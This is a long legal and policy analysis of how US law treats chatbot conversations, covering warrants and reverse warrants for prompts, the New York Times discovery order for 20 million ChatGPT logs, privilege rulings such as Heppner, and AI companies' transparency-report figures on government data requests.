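The argument for protecting prompts starts with *Warshak*, an email case, because a prompt is also content that someone wrote and entrusted to a company. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) rely on *Warshak* to argue that content is protected, and on *Chatrie* to answer the claim that users gave up their privacy by sharing the text. They caution that *Chatrie* isn't enough alone, because that case concerned location.

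Prompts can also be more revealing than emails or searches. A person who searches for "chest pain stairs" types three words, but someone who asks Claude about the same problem may add their age, medication, landlord's name and fears. Users can also return to saved chats months later, as they would to a journal. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as their own or the more it reveals about them, and both factors would favor protecting prompts.

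Gorsuch's property-based approach might also protect prompts. OpenAI's terms have let users keep ownership of what they type and given them ownership of the output, and users can delete their chats. If a chat is the user's property, the police may even be seizing it when they send a preservation letter that makes the provider save a copy. His approach offers much less protection for a classifier's score, which the company creates for its own use and the user normally never sees.

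The best argument against protection is that a chatbot's provider isn't an intermediary. Warshak's emails passed through his provider on their way to someone else, but a person who types a question into ChatGPT wants an answer from OpenAI's system. That resembles Miller giving a cheque to his bank. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the majority as asking how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it so that the company would use it. Sensitivity favours the chatbot user, but the second question is harder, because a model can't answer a prompt without using it.

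The companies' terms strengthen this argument because they allow monitoring for misuse. A prosecutor could say that *Warshak* warned about this kind of monitoring. Monitoring that helps a provider catch fraudsters and spies could then weaken every user's constitutional protection.

One federal judge has taken a similar view of conversations with Claude. On February 17, 2026, the judge let prosecutors use documents that Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had made with Claude. The judge said that users of a publicly accessible AI platform don't have "substantial privacy interests" in their conversations with it, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI Are Not Privileged* (2026). Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness* reports that the judge relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company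 to disclose data to government authorities. But the ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality, and didn't decide whether police need a warrant. It also came four months before *Chatrie*.

OpenAI made a related argument in its own defence in August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a user's privacy suit because she had accepted terms stating that the company might disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Prosecutors could quote that brief against a user, although a company can consistently hold that its terms permit its own disclosures and that the police still need a warrant.

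The arguments for protection are stronger overall. Alito pointed out that Google's terms also mentioned law enforcement, but six justices still found a search. In *Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit protected a user's email attachments even though Google scans them for abuse images. Most chatbot users surely want a machine to process their words, not an employee or a detective to read them. Google also had to process Location History to map someone's travels, yet that data kept its protection, which would be hard to explain if using a company's computer system were enough to lose it.

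No court appears to have settled whether the Constitution protects prompts held by a company. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, and Suarez and Mieczkowski still described the law as unsettled in mid-July. In June, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. But the government had a warrant, so the judge didn't have to decide whether it needed one.

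Courts may continue to leave open whether the Constitution requires a warrant for prompts. As long as OpenAI demands a warrant for content and the police get one, a defendant has little reason to raise the question. A test case is more likely to involve a smaller company that hands over conversations in response to a subpoena.

### Searching from a prompt to a person

Most warrants name a suspect's account. A reverse warrant starts from a place, a search term or a prompt and requires a company to identify the users who match it. Geofence warrants, the type that starts from a place, spread quickly once the police learned that Google could answer them. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

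The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data was issued in Maine in 2025. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material. They knew only his username, but he had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, which were unrelated to the crimes. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and he shared ChatGPT's answer with the agent.

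The agents' affidavit included two prompts and their responses. The warrant dated the Sherlock Holmes prompt to about April 18, 2025, and ordered OpenAI to provide the user's names, login details, session histories and IP addresses for that month, among other information. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government has arrested a suspect, though it isn't clear how much the spreadsheet contributed to the arrest.

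A demand of this kind can be very precise because chatbots vary their wording, so two people who ask the same question will rarely receive the same long answer. Several users might have asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but almost certainly only one received that response around that date. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited for this reason, although she expects broader ones to follow. OpenAI seems to have accepted the prompts and responses as enough to identify the account.

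A warrant for everyone who asked about a subject would be very different. Suppose the police investigating the fire in the tenant's building have no suspect and ask a provider for everyone who asked whether a cigarette can set fire to a sofa. If the provider receives a billion prompts a day and one in ten million asks this, a warrant covering the 15 days before the fire would return

1,000,000,000 × 15 / 10,000,000 = 1,500 prompts

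Even if the arsonist sent one of them, the other 1,499 probably came from people such as worried parents, crime writers and smokers. The chance that any particular prompt is the arsonist's would be 1 in 1,500, or about 0.07%. These numbers are invented, but almost any common topic would produce a long list of innocent people.

Whether such a warrant could be lawful depends on what the police need probable cause to believe. If they must have reason to suspect each person whose data they receive, a chance of 1 in 1,500 is far too low. If they only need reason to believe that the company's database contains evidence of the crime, they could often meet the standard. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a version of the second approach that Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the *Chatrie* hearing, under which it would be enough that each person was probably either a suspect or a witness. That makes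 some sense for people who were near a robbery, but not for people who asked about sofas, since they didn't witness anything.

Courts had already disagreed about reverse warrants before the Supreme Court's decision:

| Case | What the police asked Google for | Was it a search? | Was the warrant valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. Seymour*, Colorado Supreme Court (2023) | Who had searched for a house's address before an arson attack | Yes, under the state constitution | The court assumed it wasn't, but allowed the evidence |
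| *United States v. Smith*, Fifth Circuit (2024) | Whose phones were near a robbery | Yes | No, but the court allowed the evidence |
| *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2025) | Who had searched for a rape victim's name or address | Generally not | The police generally wouldn't need one |
| *Chatrie v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court (2026) | Whose phones were near a robbery | Yes | Left to the Fourth Circuit |

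*Seymour* is the most useful precedent for chatbot users. The Colorado court recognised a privacy interest in a person's search history and held that judges must examine a warrant for such data with "scrupulous exactitude", because searching for information is part of free expression. As Suarez and Mieczkowski argue, this applies even more strongly to a prompt, in which someone may set out an entire line of thought. But the court based the privacy interest on Colorado's constitution, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

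In *Kurtz*, as the lawyer Fallon summarises it, the Pennsylvania court concluded that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. If a court treated a prompt as a long search query, the police could demand it without satisfying the Fourth Amendment. But *Kurtz* predates *Chatrie*, and its reasoning now looks vulnerable because typing a question into Google is one of the most ordinary things a phone user does.

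The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Smith*, which is unrelated to the 1979 case about dialled numbers, is the strictest. To find the phones near a robbery of a postal worker in Mississippi, Google had to search the location records of all 592 million people who used the feature. The court compared this to a general warrant, the open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish, and ruled that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. Judges in the circuit are still applying that reasoning to other mass searches. In August 2026, Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* reported that another federal judge in Mississippi had rejected warrants for the records of every phone that connected to particular cell towers.

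Taken literally, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would also prohibit the Maine warrant, because OpenAI presumably had to search many users' conversations to find the one about Sherlock Holmes. This seems too strict, since only one person's data would ever reach the police. A computer that compares a sentence with a billion others and reports a single match reveals almost nothing about everyone else. A list of 1,500 people who asked about cigarettes and sofas exposes all of them. It would be better to judge a reverse warrant mainly by how many innocent people it is likely to identify.

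According to Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users' Prompts and Models' Responses* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the Stored Communications Act doesn't authorise them. The digital-rights group EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court. This would be valuable because users whose data is sought usually won't hear about the warrant in time to object. In Chatrie's case, Google made the police reduce their request.

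### What a warrant can't limit

A warrant requirement controls who may look at a conversation and for what reason, but not how many conversations are stored. In *Carpenter*, the Court worried that location records let police retrace the past movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time. How far back police can look depends on how long the company keeps the records. Lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel made the same point about chatbot logs.

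Under the same probable cause standard, police could get years of conversations if a suspect never deletes ChatGPT chats, but only about three days' worth if the suspect uses temporary Gemini chats.

Retention also affects which crimes the police can solve. Police applied for the *Chatrie* warrant 25 days after the robbery, so Google could have answered it if it kept location data for 30 days, but not if it kept the data for a week. The Maine investigators obtained their warrant in September 2025, about five months after the Sherlock Holmes prompt. If OpenAI had deleted all chats after 30 days, it could not have found that conversation, and the agents would have had to identify the administrator of the abuse sites another way.

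Shorter retention would narrow other gaps in constitutional protection. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict hackers or opponents in a civil lawsuit, and it generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. Fourth Amendment law also develops slowly. The Supreme Court took seven years to decide that the amendment applied to the search for the Midlothian robber, and the validity of the warrant was still undecided in October 2026. By then, Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

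## Chat logs in lawsuits and trials

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a US federal lawsuit can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A company can use this rule to seek an AI provider's chat logs without a warrant or probable cause. The New York Times and other news publishers used it to win an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, almost all written by people with no connection to the dispute.

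### The order to stop deleting

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training their models on its articles without permission. It also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles, and the most direct evidence of that would be in OpenAI's logs. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any logs.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, at first refused to make OpenAI save everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so without an order, so on May 13 she issued one. OpenAI had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

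The order also applied to some chats that users had already deleted. If someone deleted a conversation on April 20, 2025, OpenAI had until May 20 to remove it from its servers, so it might well have still had a copy when the order arrived. A chat deleted on April 1 should have been gone by then.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, she refused within days because she thought it was too early to judge proportionality or whether the surviving chats were a biased sample. The concern about bias was reasonable, because if people who used ChatGPT to read articles for free deleted their chats more often than others did, the remaining logs would understate the copying.

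TechRound reports that some users tried to join the case to protect their data, but Wang ruled that they weren't parties and couldn't object. That left OpenAI to argue for their privacy, although it had its own reasons for not wanting to give the publishers evidence.

On October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides to end the order. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats had ended on September 26, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which the agreement excluded to comply with privacy law. It also had to keep preserving data linked to more than 90 website domains the publishers had identified.

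### Why the publishers got all 20 million

OpenAI compresses old conversations and says it can't search their text without first decompressing them, so the parties agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, they demanded the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work.

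OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that "more than 99.99%" of the chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT reproduces articles. The figure comes from the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations are relevant to that claim. In a sample of 20 million, this would mean

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 conversations

20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200 conversations

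The percentage is fair, but the other chats could still be relevant to the case. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' articles. A chat about a sourdough recipe is a small piece of evidence for that argument, which the publishers were entitled to test. Wang made this point on December 3, when she refused to reconsider the production order.

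OpenAI had a stronger argument on proportionality. In its December brief, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding copied passages with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. Classifiers would then measure what people used ChatGPT for, without the publishers' side reading the remaining chats. The publishers had good reason to be wary of relying on their opponent's tools. But a random sample of 10,000 chats is enough to estimate the share of news-related use to within about one percentage point. The publishers could have read those 10,000 and searched the rest for copied text, which would have exposed far fewer people.

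District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome option or to explain why she hadn't. He could overturn the orders only if she had made a clear error or misapplied the law. His decision therefore establishes that a judge may order this kind of production, without deciding whether it was the best option.

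### How the judges weighed privacy

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI was de-identifying it, and a protective order restricted the use of confidential material in the case.

Sampling makes any particular conversation much less likely to be included, but it does not protect the people whose chats are selected. Each of the 20 million conversations can contain many prompts and answers.

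De-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI told the court that the process wasn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy. If the tenant's question had been in the sample, the lawyers could still have read about the heart condition and the four flights of stairs. Some people could also be re-identified from what they typed.

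The protective order limits who can read the chats, but the people allowed to read them are still strangers to the users. Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million chats to a second group of plaintiffs, who are suing over books, so more lawyers and experts would have access.

OpenAI's best precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010). A trial judge had ordered defendants to give the US financial regulator thousands of wiretapped calls. The appeals court ruled that the judge should have limited the order to relevant calls, because hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. It also said that a protective order wasn't enough, since the regulator would still hear the conversations. According to the National Law Review, Stein found the case different because ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

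Users didn't choose to send the New York Times the messages they chose to send OpenAI. A chat log differs from a wiretap recording more in how it was created than in how much harm it does when a stranger reads it. The Supreme Court has since rejected a similar argument about voluntary sharing in *Chatrie*, but that case concerned police searches and doesn't govern civil lawsuits.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had so far avoided producing its own logs from an internal tool that used OpenAI's models, partly by claiming a reporter's privilege. Journalists may have special legal grounds for protecting their sources, but the Times's position still supports OpenAI's point that a conversation can be sensitive even without a name attached.

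OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the Stored Communications Act, which might have been its strongest legal argument. Its December brief relies on court rules and earlier cases and doesn't cite the Act. If the Act covers ChatGPT, it generally prohibits OpenAI from disclosing the content of users' conversations, and it has no exception for civil discovery.

In July 2026, after Stein's ruling, the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content. If the second accusation is true, it seriously weakens OpenAI's claim that its logs were hard to search. The judge had not ruled on fair use by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against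 New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who was exempt, and what a court can't obtain

The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024 and come only from consumer accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business customers and API customers as unaffected. For the API, Wang had told the parties to use classifiers and non-content information to avoid privacy problems. OpenAI later proposed the same approach for consumers. The sample also left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so the publishers seem to have received none of the deleted conversations that Wang had made OpenAI save.

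The earlier preservation order had different exemptions. OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Wang had agreed to exclude Enterprise. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts of theirs to preserve.

If a provider has promised to delete a chat after 30 days, a court can order it to keep the chat at any point before then, but can't make it produce a conversation it never stored.

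A US court has ordered a website to start storing visitor data, which is very similar to ordering an AI provider to start storing chats. In 2007, film studios were suing TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films and deliberately kept no logs of its visitors. A federal magistrate judge in Los Angeles ruled that the visitors' data counted as stored information while it was briefly in the server's memory. She ordered the site to begin saving it, with IP addresses masked, and a district judge upheld the order. TorrentSpy soon blocked visitors from the United States.

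A ZDR prompt is also in a provider's memory while the model answers it, so a judge could apply the same reasoning. But the order would be much harder to justify for millions of business users who aren't accused of anything, and the TorrentSpy judge warned against reading her decision as a general duty to save whatever passes through memory. Even if a publisher won such an order against OpenAI, it would apply only to new prompts. Customers who heard about it could stop using the service, but they wouldn't have that choice if OpenAI secretly or belatedly failed to delete their prompts.

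Zero data retention gives less protection against a court order when the provider makes exceptions to it. For example, Anthropic stores prompts sent to its most capable models for 30 days, which creates the kind of record that Wang's order covered.

### Lawsuits about one person

Most civil litigants want a particular opponent's chats, and the easiest way to get them is to ask that opponent. ChatGPT users can open or export their own history, so a court can order them to produce it without involving OpenAI.

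OpenAI (2026) says it may object to a subpoena if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from their opponent. It accepts US civil requests only if they come from a state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for Northern California, or if a California court has approved them. The request must identify the account, the type of data and the period. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where legally possible. This gives them a chance to object, which they didn't have in the New York Times case.

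A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their apps had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation, he asked ChatGPT to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyer said the chats hadn't affected the outcome but noted that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist.

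This case is troubling because a person who sues over a mental injury makes their private thoughts relevant. Someone who has used ChatGPT instead of a therapist may have to give the defendant a far more detailed record than a therapist's notes, without the privilege that often protects those notes.

Failing to keep a complete record of prompts can also hurt a litigant. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that the other side was entitled to see them, but no one had kept them all.

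### Why talking to Claude isn't like talking to a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege lets people withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice they sought. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed it for his conversations with Claude. After learning that he was under investigation, he had used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. His lawyers hadn't asked him to prepare them, but he later shared the reports with them.

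In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the privilege claim mainly because Claude isn't a lawyer. He also found that the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them. He considered it a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't provide any, but concluded that he hadn't. Sending the reports to a lawyer afterwards didn't make them privileged, and any privileged information from Heppner's lawyers lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

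The confidentiality argument is the weakest of these. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages, yet people routinely send privileged emails to their lawyers. Rakoff cited Stein's order in the OpenAI case for the view that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in their chats, but Stein had accepted that those interests were "sincere" and found that the safeguards adequately protected them. A stricter privacy policy still wouldn't have helped Heppner, because Claude is not a lawyer.

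Rakoff left open the possibility that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, it would have counted as the lawyer's agent, like an accountant hired to explain a client's finances.

Courts disagree more about the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't cover Heppner's reports because he had written them on his own initiative and they didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy. On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI materials of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a civil suit. The judge wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI Generated Materials Warrant*. The judge reasoned that if uploading a document to an AI platform removed its protection, hardly any modern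 drafting would keep its protection.

In March, a federal court in Colorado also took a more protective view than Rakoff. The case was *Morgan v. V2X*, an employment discrimination suit described in Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt*. As in Michigan, the plaintiff had no lawyer. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) summarises both decisions as holding that using an AI tool doesn't automatically waive work product protection.

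The cases can be reconciled. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so it covers people who prepare their own case. Heppner, by contrast, was a criminal defendant with lawyers, and Rakoff thought the work-product doctrine existed to protect lawyers' thinking. State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* reads the February decisions as protecting, at most, people who represent themselves.

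Oddly, a court might well protect the chats if the tenant sued the landlord without a lawyer and used Claude to plan the case, but a judge who followed Rakoff might not if the tenant had a lawyer and consulted Claude without asking the lawyer first.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a new privilege for conversations with AI. Rakoff quoted the opposing argument from the legal scholar Ira Robbins that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a professional who has legal duties and can be disciplined. People who confide in a chatbot may need privacy as much as those who confide in a professional. But a privilege would give more protection than a warrant requirement, because it could keep a conversation out of court even when the police had obtained it lawfully.

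### Chats as evidence of a crime

The Washington Post found 12 US court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The count includes civil cases such as R.K.C.'s. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, puts it at "at least" 12. That wording is safer because police and litigants don't present in court everything they collect. One user whose chats became evidence had asked ChatGPT how much trouble they would be in for smashing several cars.

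Police often find these chats on a phone rather than getting them from an AI company. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people agree to a search when asked, even though they can generally insist on a warrant. In other cases, the provider reports the user. In a Palm Beach County, Florida, case, OpenAI told the FBI that a user had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The user, Darren Zhou, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

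The source of the evidence affects whether shorter retention by the provider could have kept it from investigators:

| Case | Where investigators got the chats | Could earlier deletion by the provider have prevented this? |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades Fire | The suspect's devices | Possibly, if the devices held no separate copy |
| Heppner | Documents and devices in his home | Probably not, since he had documents recording the chats |
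| Zhou | OpenAI's report to the FBI | Only if OpenAI had deleted them before reviewing them |
| Maine abuse sites | OpenAI, under a warrant | Yes |

Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht in October 2025 with starting a small fire in Los Angeles on New Year's Day. They said it smouldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. The evidence from his devices included a picture of a burning city that he had generated with ChatGPT months earlier, and his question about whether someone is at fault for a fire their cigarettes started.

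Investigators suggested that he asked the question to create an innocent explanation for the fire. But a person who had accidentally started a fire, or was afraid of being blamed for one, might ask the same question. The picture is even weaker evidence, because millions of people generate violent or apocalyptic images and never start a fire. He generated it months before the fire, which shows that he was thinking about fire then but doesn't show that he was planning to start one.

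A search of a phone and a demand to the provider can produce different records. The ChatGPT app loads saved conversations from the user's account, so a chat from two years ago may appear on a phone only because OpenAI still has it. If a suspect recently deleted the chat, OpenAI may have the only remaining copy. OpenAI's records of login times and IP addresses may also help show who typed a question on a shared account.

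## What transparency reports show about government demands

The best public evidence of how often governments demand chat logs comes from transparency reports, in which companies periodically publish how many government demands for user data they receive and how often they comply. Court cases can't show this because few demands for chat logs come up in open court. Google published the first major transparency report in 2010. Yahoo, Facebook and Apple followed in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance of their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish them too.

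### The AI companies' figures

OpenAI received 37 government requests in the first half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794, about 21 times as many. On average, the number doubled every five and a half months. The percentages below are the share of requests for which OpenAI disclosed any data:

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total | Accounts disclosed |
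|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 | 37 | 60 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) | 71 | 132 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) | 309 | 392 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | – |

The table leaves out the first half of 2025, so the increase from 71 to 309 took a full year. OpenAI's summary page gives the 2026 counts but not how many requests the company answered.

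Most of these requests are for information about who is behind an account rather than what they wrote. Content requests, which usually require a warrant, made up 18% of the total in early 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI answered them more often than non-content requests, perhaps because a judge has normally checked the warrant first. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. In the other nine cases, it apparently refused or had no data to give.

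OpenAI doesn't explain why requests went unanswered, so their number doesn't show how often it resisted them. The police may have sent the wrong email address or withdrawn the request. Apple separately reports the requests it challenged or rejected. In the second half of 2025, German authorities made 3,121 requests about Apple accounts, and 667 of them produced no data. Apple had challenged or rejected only 215, so at least two thirds of the 667 produced no data for some other reason.

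Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received no emergency requests, two content requests covering eight accounts, and 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts. It answered both content requests and seven of the non-content requests.

Anthropic also counts preservation requests, in which police ask it to set aside an account's data. OpenAI's reports leave these out. Anthropic received seven, covering 29 accounts, more than three times as many accounts as police demanded content from. Some of these requests may have led to warrants later, but others may have left the company holding copies that police never demanded.

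As of July 23, 2026, Anthropic's transparency hub had 2026 figures for banned accounts, but its newest report on government demands was still the late 2025 report. People outside the company could not yet tell whether demands for Claude conversations were growing as fast as those for ChatGPT conversations.

Google publishes no comparable figure for Gemini. It reports demands for the company as a whole, so a warrant for someone's Gemini chats is counted in the same total as one for their Gmail. Its statistics on child abuse reports don't separate out AI either, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Meta's totals also combine its AI assistant with its social networks. Apple's report has 17 categories, including one for credit card numbers and one for the tokens that deliver phone notifications, but none for AI.

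### Why demand is growing

The obvious explanation for the rise in government requests is that ChatGPT has more users. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* recounts that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced in August 2025 that its weekly users had quadrupled in a year. Government requests grew 4.4-fold between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, so user growth could account for nearly all of the increase up to that point.

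Requests rose another 2.6-fold within six months, which user growth alone can't explain. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and would have needed more than two billion by the following spring, or about a quarter of the world's population, to keep pace. Requests per user almost certainly rose.

Another explanation is that stored data attracts demands, or as Pfefferkorn puts it, "if you keep it, they will come". *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a similar argument made at a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. What a government can get depends on what the company has kept and whether the company can link it to a particular user.

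How much data a provider stores surely affects what police get, but the evidence is weaker that it determines how often they ask. Private Internet Access, a service that hides its customers' internet traffic and keeps no logs of it, received six subpoenas, two warrants and 38 other requests in the second quarter of 2025, and produced no logs for any of them. Anthropic had plenty of stored conversations in the first half of that year and received no requests.

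The number of demands also depends on whether police know that a company holds useful data. Google's geofence warrants increased more than elevenfold between 2018 and 2020, although its user base did not grow that much. When Forbes reported the Maine warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in October 2025, Pfefferkorn predicted that other agencies would follow once they learned that OpenAI could comply. The 2.6-fold rise came in the first full half-year after that report. OpenAI has also made demands easier to submit by giving agencies an online portal.

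This explanation fits the timing best, but some of the demand may come from OpenAI's own CyberTipline reports, since investigators who receive one may well subpoena more information about the account. If one in 200 of the reports it made in the first half of 2026 led to a subpoena, that would explain all 620 non-content requests. The true share could be far lower, and OpenAI doesn't say how many requests followed its own reports. Readers would probably view the growth differently if most of it came from child abuse cases rather than investigations of protesters.

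### How far demand could rise

OpenAI still receives far fewer government requests than older companies do. Governments made 374,516 requests to Meta in the first half of 2025, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi. At that rate, Meta receives as many requests in about nine hours as OpenAI did in the first half of 2026. Meta answered nearly 79% of the requests it received, and about 46,000 were emergency disclosures made without a court order.

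Meta has more users, of course, but not that many more. With more than three billion people on its services, it received roughly

374,516 / 3,400 million ≈ 110 requests per million users

in six months. OpenAI's 794 requests come to about one per million, even if ChatGPT still had only its 800 million users of October 2025. The gap is about a hundredfold.

Meta's history also suggests that government demands can grow faster than the user base. Facebook's first report counted about 25,000 requests for the first half of 2013. The total has since risen about 15-fold, while the number of users has roughly tripled, though part of the rise comes from Instagram and WhatsApp. The pattern isn't limited to Meta. Proton added up the accounts that Google, Apple and Meta had disclosed to US authorities over a decade and found more than 3.5 million. The figure had risen by more than 770% since the companies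 began reporting, according to IT Security Guru's *Big Tech, Big Exposure* (2026). Proton sells encrypted email and has an interest in making these numbers sound alarming. Its total may also count one person several times if police returned to the same account.

If OpenAI received requests for ChatGPT data at Meta's rate per user, it would get about 88,000 every six months. Requests may never reach that level, because police often go to Meta to find out who someone has been talking to, and a chatbot conversation usually involves nobody else. But a company that plans its retention periods around a few hundred requests may be relying on an unusually low number. Yahoo's first report, in 2013, already showed 12,444 requests from US authorities, covering 40,322 accounts, according to *Yahoo publishes first government transparency report*.

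### What is missing from the counts

The number of government requests doesn't show how many people are affected, because a single request can affect many. In the second half of 2025, authorities in mainland China made 1,260 requests to Apple about devices, only 4% of the world total, but those requests covered 422,030 devices, or 79% of the devices in all such requests worldwide. Multi-device requests often concern fraud or stolen shipments, so this isn't necessarily mass surveillance.

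OpenAI reports how many accounts it disclosed data from, but not how many accounts the authorities asked about or how much it handed over from each. A warrant counts as one request whether it covers one afternoon's chats or everything since 2023. A reverse warrant that identified 1,500 people who had asked the same question would also count as one, though the number of accounts disclosed would give some indication of its breadth.

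OpenAI's two-page report for late 2025 also has no breakdown by country, so readers can't tell whether outcomes differ between countries as much as they do in Apple's figures. Across Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Apple provided the content of accounts in response to 319 requests, and 293 of those came from mainland China, where Apple stores Chinese customers' data. Germany made seven times as many account requests as China but obtained content only twice.

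US law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands affecting 0 to 249 accounts for the second half of 2025, the same range as for the first half of 2024. The number of demands could have risen from 1 to 249 without changing the published range. At the top of the range, the demands would have affected nearly three times as many accounts as the 84 whose content OpenAI disclosed through ordinary legal process. Some of them might have been National Security Letters, however, which can't obtain content. Companies can report narrower ranges if they wait longer to publish. Anthropic uses ranges of 0 to 99 and publishes them after a one-year delay.

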